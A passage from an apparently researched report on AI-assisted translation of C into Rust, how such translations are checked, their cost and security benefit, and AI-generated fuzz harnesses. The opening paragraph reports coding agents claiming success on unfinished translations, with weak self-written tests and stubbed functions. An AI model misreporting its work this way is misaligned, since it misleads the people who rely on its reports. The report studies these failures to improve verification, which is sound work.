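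Farrukh and colleagues also found that agents reported success on unfinished work. A plain coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-Coder, translated a 1,212-line pattern-matching program in a single pass. The result compiled and passed the tests the agent had written, but those tests covered 3% of the original test cases, and the agent had implemented only 64.4% of the functions. With some models, agents replaced the marker for an unwritten function with a to-do comment and moved on. ORBIT therefore uses conventional software to look for such gaps and to recompile the code after an agent reports that it compiled.

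With these controls, all 24 programs in a second trial compiled, and 22 passed their tests. C2Rust's output compiled for 15 programs and passed the tests for only five. Crashes caused most of the test failures. C2Rust did much better in the studies described earlier, which suggests that even a rule-based translator's reputation for preserving behavior depends on the programs chosen.

### Ways to compare two programs

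A small function from Hassnain's study is useful for comparing the main methods of checking translations. The C version computes the hexagonal numbers (1, 6, 15, 28 and so on) with the formula n(2n − 1). A translation system called VERT turned the formula into a Rust loop that adds up 2i − 1 for every i from 1 to n. That sum is n², so the Rust version returns the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Adding up 4i − 3 would have been correct. The C and Rust versions agree when n is 0 or 1 and differ for every larger n.

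Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. In the hexagonal example, the C returns 15 for n = 3 and the Rust returns 9. Differential fuzzing automatically generates a huge number of inputs for this comparison. A difference proves that the translation is wrong, provided the C is well defined on that input. Matching results don't rule out errors on inputs that weren't tried. Almost any input exposes the hexagonal error, but a fuzzer may never generate the input that triggers an error affecting one value in four billion.

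Symbolic execution replaces n with an unknown and works out what each version would compute along each path through the code. A solver, a program that reasons about formulas, then looks for a value of n that makes the results differ. One analysis covers all the inputs that follow the same path. However, every branch and loop multiplies the number of paths. The tool also has to use simplified stand-ins for code it cannot follow, so it can miss translation errors in that code.

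Bounded model checking also uses a solver, but it looks for any input within a fixed limit that violates a stated condition, such as "the two results are equal". If it finds none, the condition holds for every input within the limit. With n limited to 0 and 1, it would correctly prove that the two hexagonal functions are equal for those values, and it would find the error only if the limit were raised to at least 2. Only a proof without such limits, which Galois is aiming for with CLEAR, could cover all inputs. Even that proof would depend on a correct definition of "equal".

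Mutation testing checks the quality of the tests. A researcher plants small errors in working code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and counts how many the tests catch. A low score means the tests would probably miss real errors too. A high score is weaker evidence that they would catch real errors, because a language model's mistakes may be very different from the planted ones.

According to VERT's records, the faulty hexagonal function passed both a fuzzer and a bounded model checker. Hassnain found that the released fuzzing command only replayed saved inputs, and VERT's release contains none for this function. The model-checking harness ran the Rust code at the fixed value 12 and a copy of the C code at 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compares the results. Even a proper comparison at 0 and 1 would not have revealed the fault.

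The records do not show how VERT's developers originally ran the fuzzer, so they may have done more than replay saved inputs. Hassnain therefore also had the fuzzer generate inputs for 30 seconds per function. It reported failures for 24 of 36 defective functions that work on whole numbers, but only six of these reports were real differences on inputs for which the C code's behavior was well defined, and a developer would have had to separate those six from the false alarms.

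### Eleven translators re-tested

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust and report a success rate from an automatic check. Many of them, like IDEAS, test the Rust during translation and try again after a failure. Passing those tests is weak evidence that the Rust matches the original program, because the system keeps trying until it passes. A better test uses held-out inputs, which the system has not seen. Of the 25 systems that run inputs during translation, six, including ACTOR, Reboot and ORBIT, report results on held-out inputs. Heimdall is the only one of the 34 systems whose check was tested on translations known to be wrong.

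Hassnain could run both the released C and the released Rust for eleven systems, and found defective translations from all eleven. In 126 translations there were 160 defects, each a separate cause of wrong output or a crash. Of these, 93 were outright errors on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 more, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C. The last involved an unusual operation on a negative number.

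The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, and 56 of those contained an outright error. The last column of the table shows the share of planted bugs that Hassnain's tests caught.

| System | Its own check | What Hassnain tested | Defective | Accepted by its own check | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzing, bounded model checking | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | 60–78% |
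| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| SACTOR | Whole-program tests | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | up to 63% |
| C2SaferRust | Whole-program tests | 4 programs | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| AdaTrans | Examples, then fuzzing | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | Functional tests | 94 programs | 14 | 1 | not given |
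| FLOURINE | Differential fuzzing | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| RustAssure | Symbolic execution | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | no record | not given |
| Syzygy | Equivalence tests | 1 program | 1 | no record | not given |
| PtrTrans | Unit tests | 1 library | 1 | no record | 91% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because some systems translated tiny exercises and others translated whole programs. VERT alone accounts for more than half of the defective translations that the systems' own checks accepted. The ACTOR row is more relevant to TRACTOR, because ACTOR translated programs from DARPA's test collection and the hidden tests were the benchmark's own. Over half of the 26 wrongly accepted ACTOR translations differ from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, C's functions accept a space before "12", but Rust's usual function rejects it. Whether this difference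 matters depends on who uses the program, but it could break a script that has worked for years.

### Why the checks accepted wrong programs

For 81 of the 86 translations, the released check never compared the original program and the translation on an input that exposes the defect. In the text-buffer library that His2Trans translated, one function should append a given number of characters. The Rust version ignores the number, so a request to append one character of "hello" appends all five. His2Trans had replaced the project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which called this function. The project's original test for the function fails on the Rust version.

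Even a very large number of tests can miss a difference between a translation and the original program. Syzygy translated a compression program from C to Rust, and its developers reported a million successful tests on random texts of 10 to 10 million characters. Those tests did not include an empty text, for which the C program writes a short closing block and the Rust translation writes nothing.

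Three other checks ran an input that exposed the defect but compared only part of the result. SACTOR left a stub in a poker program that returned "true" for every card. The program's own test printed an error message, but its exit code still signaled success, and SACTOR checked only the exit code. This stub makes the poker odds wrong, but a similar one in a permission check could give everyone access, even if it were written entirely in safe Rust.

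RustMap's check of the compression program bzip2 was also too lenient. Every file that the Rust version wrote began with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary bzip2 program would reject it. The check missed this error because it ran the files through a recovery tool, which repaired them, before decompressing them.

In C2SaferRust's translation of `tail`, a command that prints the end of a file, `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines instead of the last three bytes. The C program stores the choice between lines and bytes in a global variable named `count_lines`, which the printing code reads later. C2SaferRust started with working Rust code from C2Rust and had a language model rewrite it. The rewritten code stored the choice in a new local variable and never updated the global one, so the printing code still assumed that the user wanted lines. The compiler could not catch the mistake because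 using the wrong variable breaks none of Rust's rules.

C2SaferRust's test log records this rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain ran the same tests on the released program, one failed because of the defect. FLOURINE's release had a similar mismatch. Its fuzzer had rejected all six defective files, but the developers released them among the successes, apparently because the release contains the first attempt at each function instead of the accepted one.

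FLOURINE's fuzzer and ACTOR's recorded tests nevertheless rejected faulty translations when they compared the full output on an input that exposed the defect. Hassnain recommends comparing every output on held-out inputs, confirming that a verifier reaches the comparison, releasing exactly the code that passed the check, and reporting how well the check catches known errors.

### What the re-test could have missed

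Hassnain's own tests have gaps too. On C2SaferRust's programs, they caught only 20% of 1,892 planted bugs, and most of the missed bugs were in code that the tests never ran. These programs therefore probably contain more defects than the nine Hassnain found, and the total of 160 is best read as a minimum.

Sorting the differences into defects also required judgment. An AI assistant sorted them first, and a human author then labeled a sample of 12 cases without seeing the assistant's answers. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed about whether to count two cases. Hassnain also added three of the five exclusion rules after seeing which cases they would exclude, although those three rules removed only three candidate defects.

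The results do not give an error rate for today's best translators, because Hassnain could test only systems with usable releases, several of which date from 2024 or 2025 and used older language models. Better models probably make fewer mistakes, but a check that never compares the translation with the original can still report a convincingly high success rate without showing that the two programs behave the same.

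### Lost speed

A translation can match every output of the original program and still be too slow to use. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Performance Go?*, compared the speed of 20 real C projects with that of their C2Rust translations. They studied eight of the projects in detail, timing 19 tasks such as compressing a file. Twelve tasks ran more than 3% slower than in C, including eight that ran more than 25% slower, and the worst took 62.2% longer. In the other twelve projects, the largest slowdown was in a library that reads web traffic, where processing responses took almost four times as long as in C.

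The slowdown varies greatly within a single project. The xxHash library offers several ways to compute a short fingerprint of data. On the same input, one ran as fast in Rust as in C, while another took 62.2% longer in Rust.

Rust's safety checks account for some of the slowdown. While decompressing a file, bzip2 fills a table of 256 entries, writing to position 16i + j, where i and j are both below 16. The highest possible position is 255, so the program can never write past the end. The C version has no check. The Rust compiler adds one to each access and can't remove it, even though it is unnecessary, because of how C2Rust rearranged the code. Elsewhere in bzip2, such checks also keep the compiler from using single instructions that process several values at once. Other slowdowns have nothing to do with safety. In xxHash, for example, C2Rust dropped a directive for the compiler to merge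 a small, frequently used function into the code that calls it.

These measurements concern rule-based translation, and Rust from a language model may be faster or slower. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) evaluates three automatic translators and reports slowdowns, problems with parallel execution and a risk that programs will stop unexpectedly. None of the three consistently matched human translations, although the human translations also had parts that were hard to read or unidiomatic.

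Much of the lost speed can be recovered. Yuan and colleagues built a tool, PerfR, that finds the slowest parts of a translation and has GPT-5.4 rewrite them according to rules drawn from the eight projects. It keeps a change only if the outputs stay the same and the program gets faster. On the twelve other projects, PerfR sped up 40 of 41 tasks, and 18 of them became faster than the original C. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model without these rules, changed the output of four tasks while trying to speed them up. Because optimizing a translation can introduce new errors, every faster version needs to be compared with the original C again.

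## What large-scale translation costs and what security it buys

Translating a program, checking it and restoring its speed is worthwhile only if attackers then find fewer flaws in it. AI-translated code is too new for anyone to have measured this over several years. The best real-world evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, whose developers began moving new work to Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019.

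### Android's falling count of memory errors

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, so the drop in share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. There were 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025), 85 in 2022 (the security company ThreatDown), and a projected 36 in 2024, based on 27 by September (Google).

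If these counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. Android still needs a lot of patching. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, describes one month's fixes for flaws of all kinds.

Vander Stoep also compares vulnerabilities per line of code. Developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of close to 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. This somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even if Android's Rust contained another 50 undiscovered flaws of this kind, its rate would still be about a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

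The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and developers fixed it before release. It was in unsafe Rust, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable, because the allocator surrounds larger blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, and an overflow into one of them crashes the program. Safe code also depends on other people's unsafe code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory errors in Rust's standard libraries, including some that entirely safe programs can trigger.

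Rust seems to have made Android's developers faster as well. Their Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than their C++ changes, and they had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, but the comparison wasn't randomized, so the easier projects may have gone to Rust. An AI translation that maintainers find hard to read may not bring the same benefit.

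### Why old code has fewer flaws

Android's developers achieved most of this without translating old code. They wrote new features in memory-safe languages and left the existing C and C++ largely alone, except to fix bugs. In 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages.

The number of memory errors fell anyway because most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix them. Google models this as exponential decay. After t years, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of the original flaws remains, where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google's simulation uses a lifetime of 2.5 years, based on Android and similar projects, so half the flaws are gone after about 21 months, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022, the factor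 is 3.4.

Translating a line of five-year-old C removes far fewer flaws, on average, than writing a new line in Rust instead of C avoids, which weakens the case for translating everything. The translation is also new code, so it may contain mistakes that nobody has had time to find. Google concluded that it did not need to rewrite all its old code and invested in making Rust work smoothly alongside C++.

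There are still good reasons to translate some old code. Android grows quickly, so its developers can change the mix of languages just by writing new features in Rust, but that won't work for a small library that has barely changed in ten years. The decay rates also depend on how fast people found flaws in the past, and AI tools may help both attackers and defenders find the remaining ones sooner. Finally, an average over millions of lines may not reflect the risk in old code that reads untrusted files.

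### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor* (2025), Bradley and Sastry proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. They want the work done by a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up for one technical goal and a limited time. They also considered another DARPA project and a team inside government, but thought an independent body could more easily attract talent, accept private money and change course as AI improved.

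They would choose libraries by popularity, security importance, state of maintenance and difficulty of translation. Good candidates are part of widely used software, have few maintainers, and have enough tests to check a translation. Dnsmasq, which handles network names and addresses in many home routers, meets at least the first two conditions. It had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed several buffer overflows in it in 2017. The third condition may rule out many of the libraries that most need help, since a lone volunteer seldom has time to write a thorough test suite.

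The five-year budget is $98.15 million. Of that, $69.9 million would cover 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. Another $10 million would go to grants for maintainers, $5 million to AI services, and $5 million to outside security testing. The rest is overhead. Bradley and Sastry asked the US government for $50–75 million and hoped technology companies would contribute 30–40% of the total. They suggested DARPA and the National Science Foundation as funders but did not name anyone who had agreed to pay.

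### The cost per line

The proposal's cost works out to about 98 cents per line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of legacy software, or $1,000 per line. In Intel's libgit2 trial, reported by Arvinte and Cornelius, the model calls cost about 2.3 cents per line.

In 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, the popular tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, does not guarantee memory safety. The model fees were about $165,000 at list prices, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

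| Project or estimate | What the money covers | Total | Lines | Per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate | Rewriting legacy software | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor | The whole project | $98.15 million | 100 million | 98 cents |
| The Great Refactor | AI services only | $5 million | 100 million | 5 cents |
| Bun | Model fees | $165,000 | 535,496 | 31 cents |
| IDEAS on libgit2 | Model fees | about $2,500 | about 112,000 | 2.3 cents |

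Most of the difference between paying cents and paying dollars per line comes from work other than generating code. Intel spent 2.3 cents per line on a libgit2 program that compiled but crashed on its first real task. Bun's model fees per line were over ten times higher, partly because they also covered AI reviewers that checked every change and agents that worked through the failing tests. At Bun's rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million in model fees, six times what the Great Refactor allows, although prices may fall.

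Human review has replaced translation as the main bottleneck, as Bradley and Sastry themselves say. If their 15 Rust engineers divided 100 million lines over five years, each would have to approve about 5,300 lines every working day, which is too many for anyone to read carefully. The plan therefore depends on automatic checks that are much more reliable than many of those Hassnain re-tested.

Somebody has to integrate the translated library into the programs that use it, and its maintainers have to agree to adopt it. Wallach says TRACTOR must ultimately convince teams to abandon their old C code, which he calls "a high bar" that requires evidence. A volunteer who knows C but not Rust would be responsible for code they cannot easily repair. This is why the Great Refactor budgets for grants and five people to help with adoption. If the maintainers refuse, users will probably keep running the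 C version.

The $1,000 estimate may be much too high for a well-tested program whose developers are still around. Sumner thought that three engineers who knew Bun thoroughly could have translated it by hand in about a year. At the salaries and overheads in Bradley and Sastry's budget, that work would cost about $1.60 per line. For old software with few tests and no remaining developers, most of the work would be finding out what the code is supposed to do.

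Bradley and Sastry estimate that their project would save $2 billion. They assume that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. The expected cost per flaw is then $27,000, so to save $2 billion the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors, or 740 per million lines. That is close to the historical density in Android's C and C++. If that figure is the density in new code and the chosen libraries are five years old, Google's decay factors would reduce the saving to between $270 million and $590 million. The project would still pay for itself, provided that people used the translations.

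### Parsers first

When money and reviewers are limited, which code gets translated matters more than how much. Wallach would start with parsers, which read data formats such as PDF, GIF or JSON. A parser turns untrusted input into data that the rest of the program trusts, so it is often the first code an attacker can reach. Wallach says hand-written parsers in C and C++ are "arguably" the source of 80% of CVEs. That figure is rough, but the case for starting with parsers doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

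Even parsers for a simple format like JSON have flaws. Wallach had Gemini collect known ones, with a warning that the list needed checking. One listed flaw made the cJSON library read past the end of its buffer if a piece of text ended with a backslash. More complex formats give programmers more chances to make mistakes. In December 2026, Google fixed flaws in Android's video decoder and internet calling system that could let attackers run code without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026).

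Parsers are also relatively easy to check after translation. They usually take a file and return data, and common formats have millions of real files on which to compare the old and new versions.

Large companies are already selective about which code they replace. Chromium's developers have replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions. WhatsApp has replaced much of its C++ code for handling media with Rust, as the Rust Foundation's *Rust at Scale* describes. Google added one Rust component to the modem in its Pixel 10 phone and did not rewrite the rest, according to Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026).

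Logic errors survive translation. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeTrans* that some classes of C vulnerability persist in the translated Rust. OpenNET's *Уязвимости в Rust-библиотеках zip-rs и librsvg* (2026) describes a logic error in zip-rs, a Rust library for ZIP archives with about 10 million downloads a week. The library's two ways of reading an archive relied on different headers, so an attacker could make an archive that appeared to a virus scanner to contain a harmless picture but unpacked a malicious program. The flaw received the maximum severity rating of 10.

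### A GIF library in production

The clearest example of an AI-assisted C translation in production is Google's translation of giflib, a library for parsing GIF images, described in *Scaling Memory Safety*. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, had Gemini translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust (何, 2026, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*) while keeping the library's interface. People still had to correct how the Rust code handled pointers, especially where it exchanged data with C programs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that such translations need continuing human oversight.

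The engineers ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and required the decoded images to match bit for bit. They also fuzzed the code for six days with 200 million generated inputs. The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C: an unusual case that the decompression code mishandled and a write past the end of a buffer. An earlier patch had introduced the buffer error, which fits Google's finding that flaws cluster in recent changes.

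Outside researchers later reported the same buffer error, now listed as CVE-2026-26740. By then Google's production systems were running the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them. NVD's *CVE-2026-26740*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a denial-of-service attack, which is less serious than taking over the machine. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* still listed three releases of the Linux distribution as vulnerable in June 2026.

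The Rust version is about as fast as the C version. Google also stopped running the image decoder in a sandbox, which shortened the longest delays but removed a second layer of protection. Android's near-miss with CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder written in Rust, shows that such decoders can still need that layer.

The giflib project is convincing because the engineers compared complete outputs on a huge number of real files. But the library is tiny, and the Great Refactor's target equals about 33,000 libraries of this size, many of them for tasks with no ready supply of test files.

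### Bun's eleven-day translation

Bun shows that AI agents can translate a much larger program under favorable conditions. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to expressing Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran 64 agents in parallel, which undid each other's changes until he restricted the commands they could use. Two AI reviewers examined each change before it was accepted. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in the first complete version before starting on the tests, and the whole job took eleven days.

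The Rust version has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, since June 17, 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that it starts slightly faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he had an interest in showing what the company's model could do. Others can at least check that the translation is in use, as Willison did when he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. A quiet launch is good evidence that the translation works in daily use, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

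Gergely attributes the success partly to an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knew the program well. The neglected libraries that Bradley and Sastry want to secure often have neither. Bun's creator also wanted the change, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant maintainer.

### Canonical's research project

Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is moving more slowly. Ubuntu has already adopted Rust versions of standard command-line tools and of `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. Both came from established projects with mature tests and committed maintainers. In August 2026, Canonical announced a three-year PhD project with the University of Bristol, with matching public funding, to address C programs that have no such replacement.

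*Investing in automated C to Rust translation* describes a planned system meant to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C into safe, maintainable Rust. The system will divide a program into parts, translate them with specially trained language models, compare the result with the original C through fuzzing and formal methods, and try to repair any faults. The researchers will treat the generated code as untrusted until they have evidence that it behaves correctly.

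They will try the system on AppArmor, which limits what programs on Ubuntu may do, and on snap-confine, which isolates programs installed as Ubuntu's "snap" packages. Both are hard cases because a mistake in either could weaken the protection around many other programs. Canonical has not committed to replacing either with the translated version.

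## AI-written test harnesses for fuzzing

Most C code will stay in C for years, whatever happens to the translation projects, so its maintainers still have to find its flaws. Much of that work relies on fuzzing, which also exposed the two old faults in giflib. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. It does not need AI, but it does need a harness, a small program that connects it to the code under test, and language models can now write one.

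### How a fuzzer explores a program

Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, uses a tiny C program to explain the method. It reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. If both numbers lie between 0 and 999, blind guessing takes about a million attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer does much better because it records which parts of the program each input reaches. It repeats four steps:

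1. Take an input from the collection and change it slightly.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the collection.
4. If the program crashes, save the input and report the crash.

An input that starts with 42 reaches the second comparison, so the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations. If the fuzzer changes one number at a time, it needs about a thousand attempts to find each number, or about two thousand in all.

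Many memory errors don't cause a crash. In the password program, for example, the ninth letter overwrites a flag, and the program prints its welcome message instead of crashing. So developers usually fuzz programs with sanitizers turned on. These are the same inserted checks that Hassnain used to detect undefined behavior, and they stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

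### Why fuzz targets were the bottleneck

A library runs only when another program calls it, so to fuzz one, a developer writes a fuzz target, or harness. The harness turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the library's functions in a sensible order and frees the memory afterward. The fuzzer can change only the bytes, so it can reach only the code that the harness's calls lead to.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the compression library zlib that sets up a data stream and calls `deflate` to compress it. A gzip file can also have an optional header, which a program must supply through a separate call before compressing. The harness never makes that call, so no input can reach the part of `deflate` that handles the header's extra data.

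Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. After five months, it covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. It now covers about 1,300 projects.

Even so, Google estimated in 2023 that the service reached only about 30% of a project's code on average. The main obstacle was the work of writing more targets, not computing power, and the maintainers who knew the code were often volunteers. Google estimated that this work would take a day or more for the small XML library tinyxml2. Doing the same for every project would have taken several years.

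### From an untested function to a working target

*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the first full description of OSS-Fuzz-Gen, the system Google built to automate this work. A conventional tool, Fuzz Introspector, identifies functions that the existing targets barely reach. A language model then receives the function's code and project information such as type definitions and existing tests, and writes a target. If the target doesn't compile, the model gets the compiler's errors and tries again.

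The system fuzzes a working target for a few minutes. One AI agent studies which code the run reached and suggests improvements. If the run crashed, another agent uses a debugger to judge whether the library or the target caused the crash. The system then revises the target based on their comments. It repeats this cycle until it finds a genuine bug, coverage stops rising, or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The model calls cost less than a dollar per target.

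Google reported its first results in August 2023. The generated targets initially did not compile, but after engineers improved the prompts, line coverage of tinyxml2 rose from 38% to 69% without further human help. In the encryption library OpenSSL, a generated target rediscovered the flaw CVE-2022-3602 in code that no target had previously reached.

By November 2024, AI-generated fuzz targets had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. Google also reported 26 new vulnerabilities, although OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed the affected projects for hundreds of thousands of hours. The list later grew to 30 bugs, 19 of which were reads outside an array or other block of memory. According to Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, a copy of the system's documentation, the existing targets could not have reached any of the 30 bugs.

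Percentage gains for single projects can exaggerate the improvement. The largest was in oneDNN, a neural network library, where coverage rose about 7,000%, from 77 lines to 5,434. The old targets had compiled only 210 lines of the library, so almost any new target would have produced a very large percentage increase.

### The OpenSSL flaw

The best-known of the 26 vulnerabilities is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and a fix came out a month later. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes no existing human-written target could have found it.

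The error is in low-level functions for certain elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption. If a program lets a stranger supply the values that define a curve, some invalid values make OpenSSL read or write outside an array. OpenSSL (2024) warned that this could crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code, but rated the severity low. Almost no software accepts such values. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9143* explains that ordinary web certificates use an encoding that cannot express them. The discovery is good evidence that generated targets reach code people have overlooked, but much weaker evidence that they prevent attacks.

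### Newer systems

Later systems produce better targets. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, QuartetFuzz, with two others and with human-written targets for 100 functions. All three AI systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A target counted as working if it compiled and reached any of the library's code.

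| Who wrote the targets | Working targets | Average lines covered | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 100 of 100 | 17.7% | not given |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 of 100 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 of 100 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 of 100 | 10.8% | $2.43 |

The coverage figures are low because each run lasted ten minutes and started without any example inputs. Sheng and colleagues chose human-written targets that were known to work, so the 100% in the first row was guaranteed.

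Before any long fuzzing run, QuartetFuzz tests its own harness with inputs designed to expose mistakes in it. When Sheng and colleagues switched this step off, the number of working targets fell from 96 to 84. The twelve lost targets all compiled and ran, but never reached the function they were supposed to test.

Given only a library's source code, FuzzAgent's agents work out how to build it, collect example inputs, write harnesses and examine crashes. On 20 libraries, FuzzAgent reached 45% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz targets, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library. It also found 102 new bugs, 90 of which maintainers have acknowledged or fixed. Lyu and colleagues combined two of the bugs in libaom, a video library that Chromium uses, into a way for an attacker to run code remotely when a particular encoding feature is on.

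FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that the QuartetFuzz team generated 472 harnesses for 58 Chromium-related libraries in two weeks and filed 30 vulnerabilities. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a system in development that has helped find real vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. *LibLMFuzz* (Hardgrove and Hastings, 2025) describes a method meant for closed-source software, in which a model wrote harnesses for four widely used Linux libraries from the compiled code alone. The model produced harnesses for all 558 functions that a fuzzer could call, and about three quarters of them ran properly the first time. However, as the zlib example shows, a harness that calls a function does not necessarily test it well.

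### False crashes

A faulty harness can crash a library that works correctly. Amusuo and colleagues give an example from libraw, which reads camera images. Its function `crxDecodePlane` expects a finished image object, which other parts of the library prepare. A harness instead passed it a block of random bytes, which the function treated as an image object. It read outside the block and crashed. If every real caller supplies a proper object, no attacker can cause that crash.

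OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to false crashes because it often targets functions deep inside a program, bypassing the checks that input would normally pass first. In tests on 1,555 functions, it produced about 4,800 crashes, and its own analysis marked 70% of them as false.

Some false crashes are hard to recognize. One harness for libaom let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. With the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the image. The sanitizer reported what looked like an ordinary buffer overflow several calls deep in libaom's own code, and PromeFuzz wrongly attributed it to the library.

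Lyu and colleagues manually checked crashes that several systems had classified as library bugs. They found false positives in 315 of 316 cases for PromeFuzz, 84 of 89 for PromptFuzz, an older system, and 26 of 128 for FuzzAgent, which inspects the program's memory at the moment of the crash. Better models should reduce FuzzAgent's errors further, since a newer model correctly judged 14 of 20 FuzzAgent mistakes they gave it.

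Filtering out false crashes may also discard real bugs. Amusuo and colleagues added an agent to OSS-Fuzz-Gen that checks whether a crash could happen when the program starts from its normal entry points. The agent rejected 57 to 65% of the crashes that the earlier analysis had attributed to the program, but when the researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses, they found only half reliable. In one case, a function in the data-format library FlatBuffers read the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that it held at least two. The agent dismissed the crash because the project's own command-line tool checks the buffer first, although other programs that use the library may not.

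False reports take up maintainers' time. Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses, and 58% never replied. Those that did were mainly worried because earlier automated tools had flooded them with false reports. QuartetFuzz has done better so far, with two of its 42 reports rejected, although 11 were still awaiting review.

Human-written harnesses have mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used their system to audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running, for about $720 in total. They reported 53 as faulty, and maintainers have confirmed 45. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses caused false crashes. Others tested almost nothing or hid real bugs. One OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order. After it was repaired, it exposed a bug that had been in the library for over 25 years and caused a read past the end of a buffer.

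*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits OSS-Fuzz with a "near-zero false positive rate". This is compatible with OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 70% false positive rate, which is measured on raw crashes from experimental targets before anyone reports them. OSS-Fuzz mostly runs targets that people wrote for their own projects. Since July 2026, it has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports.

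### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer detects only crashes, hangs and the errors its sanitizers flag. If a program returns the wrong answer or lets in an unauthorized user, the run looks normal. One example of such an error is the logic error in zip-rs that let a malicious archive pass as a harmless picture.

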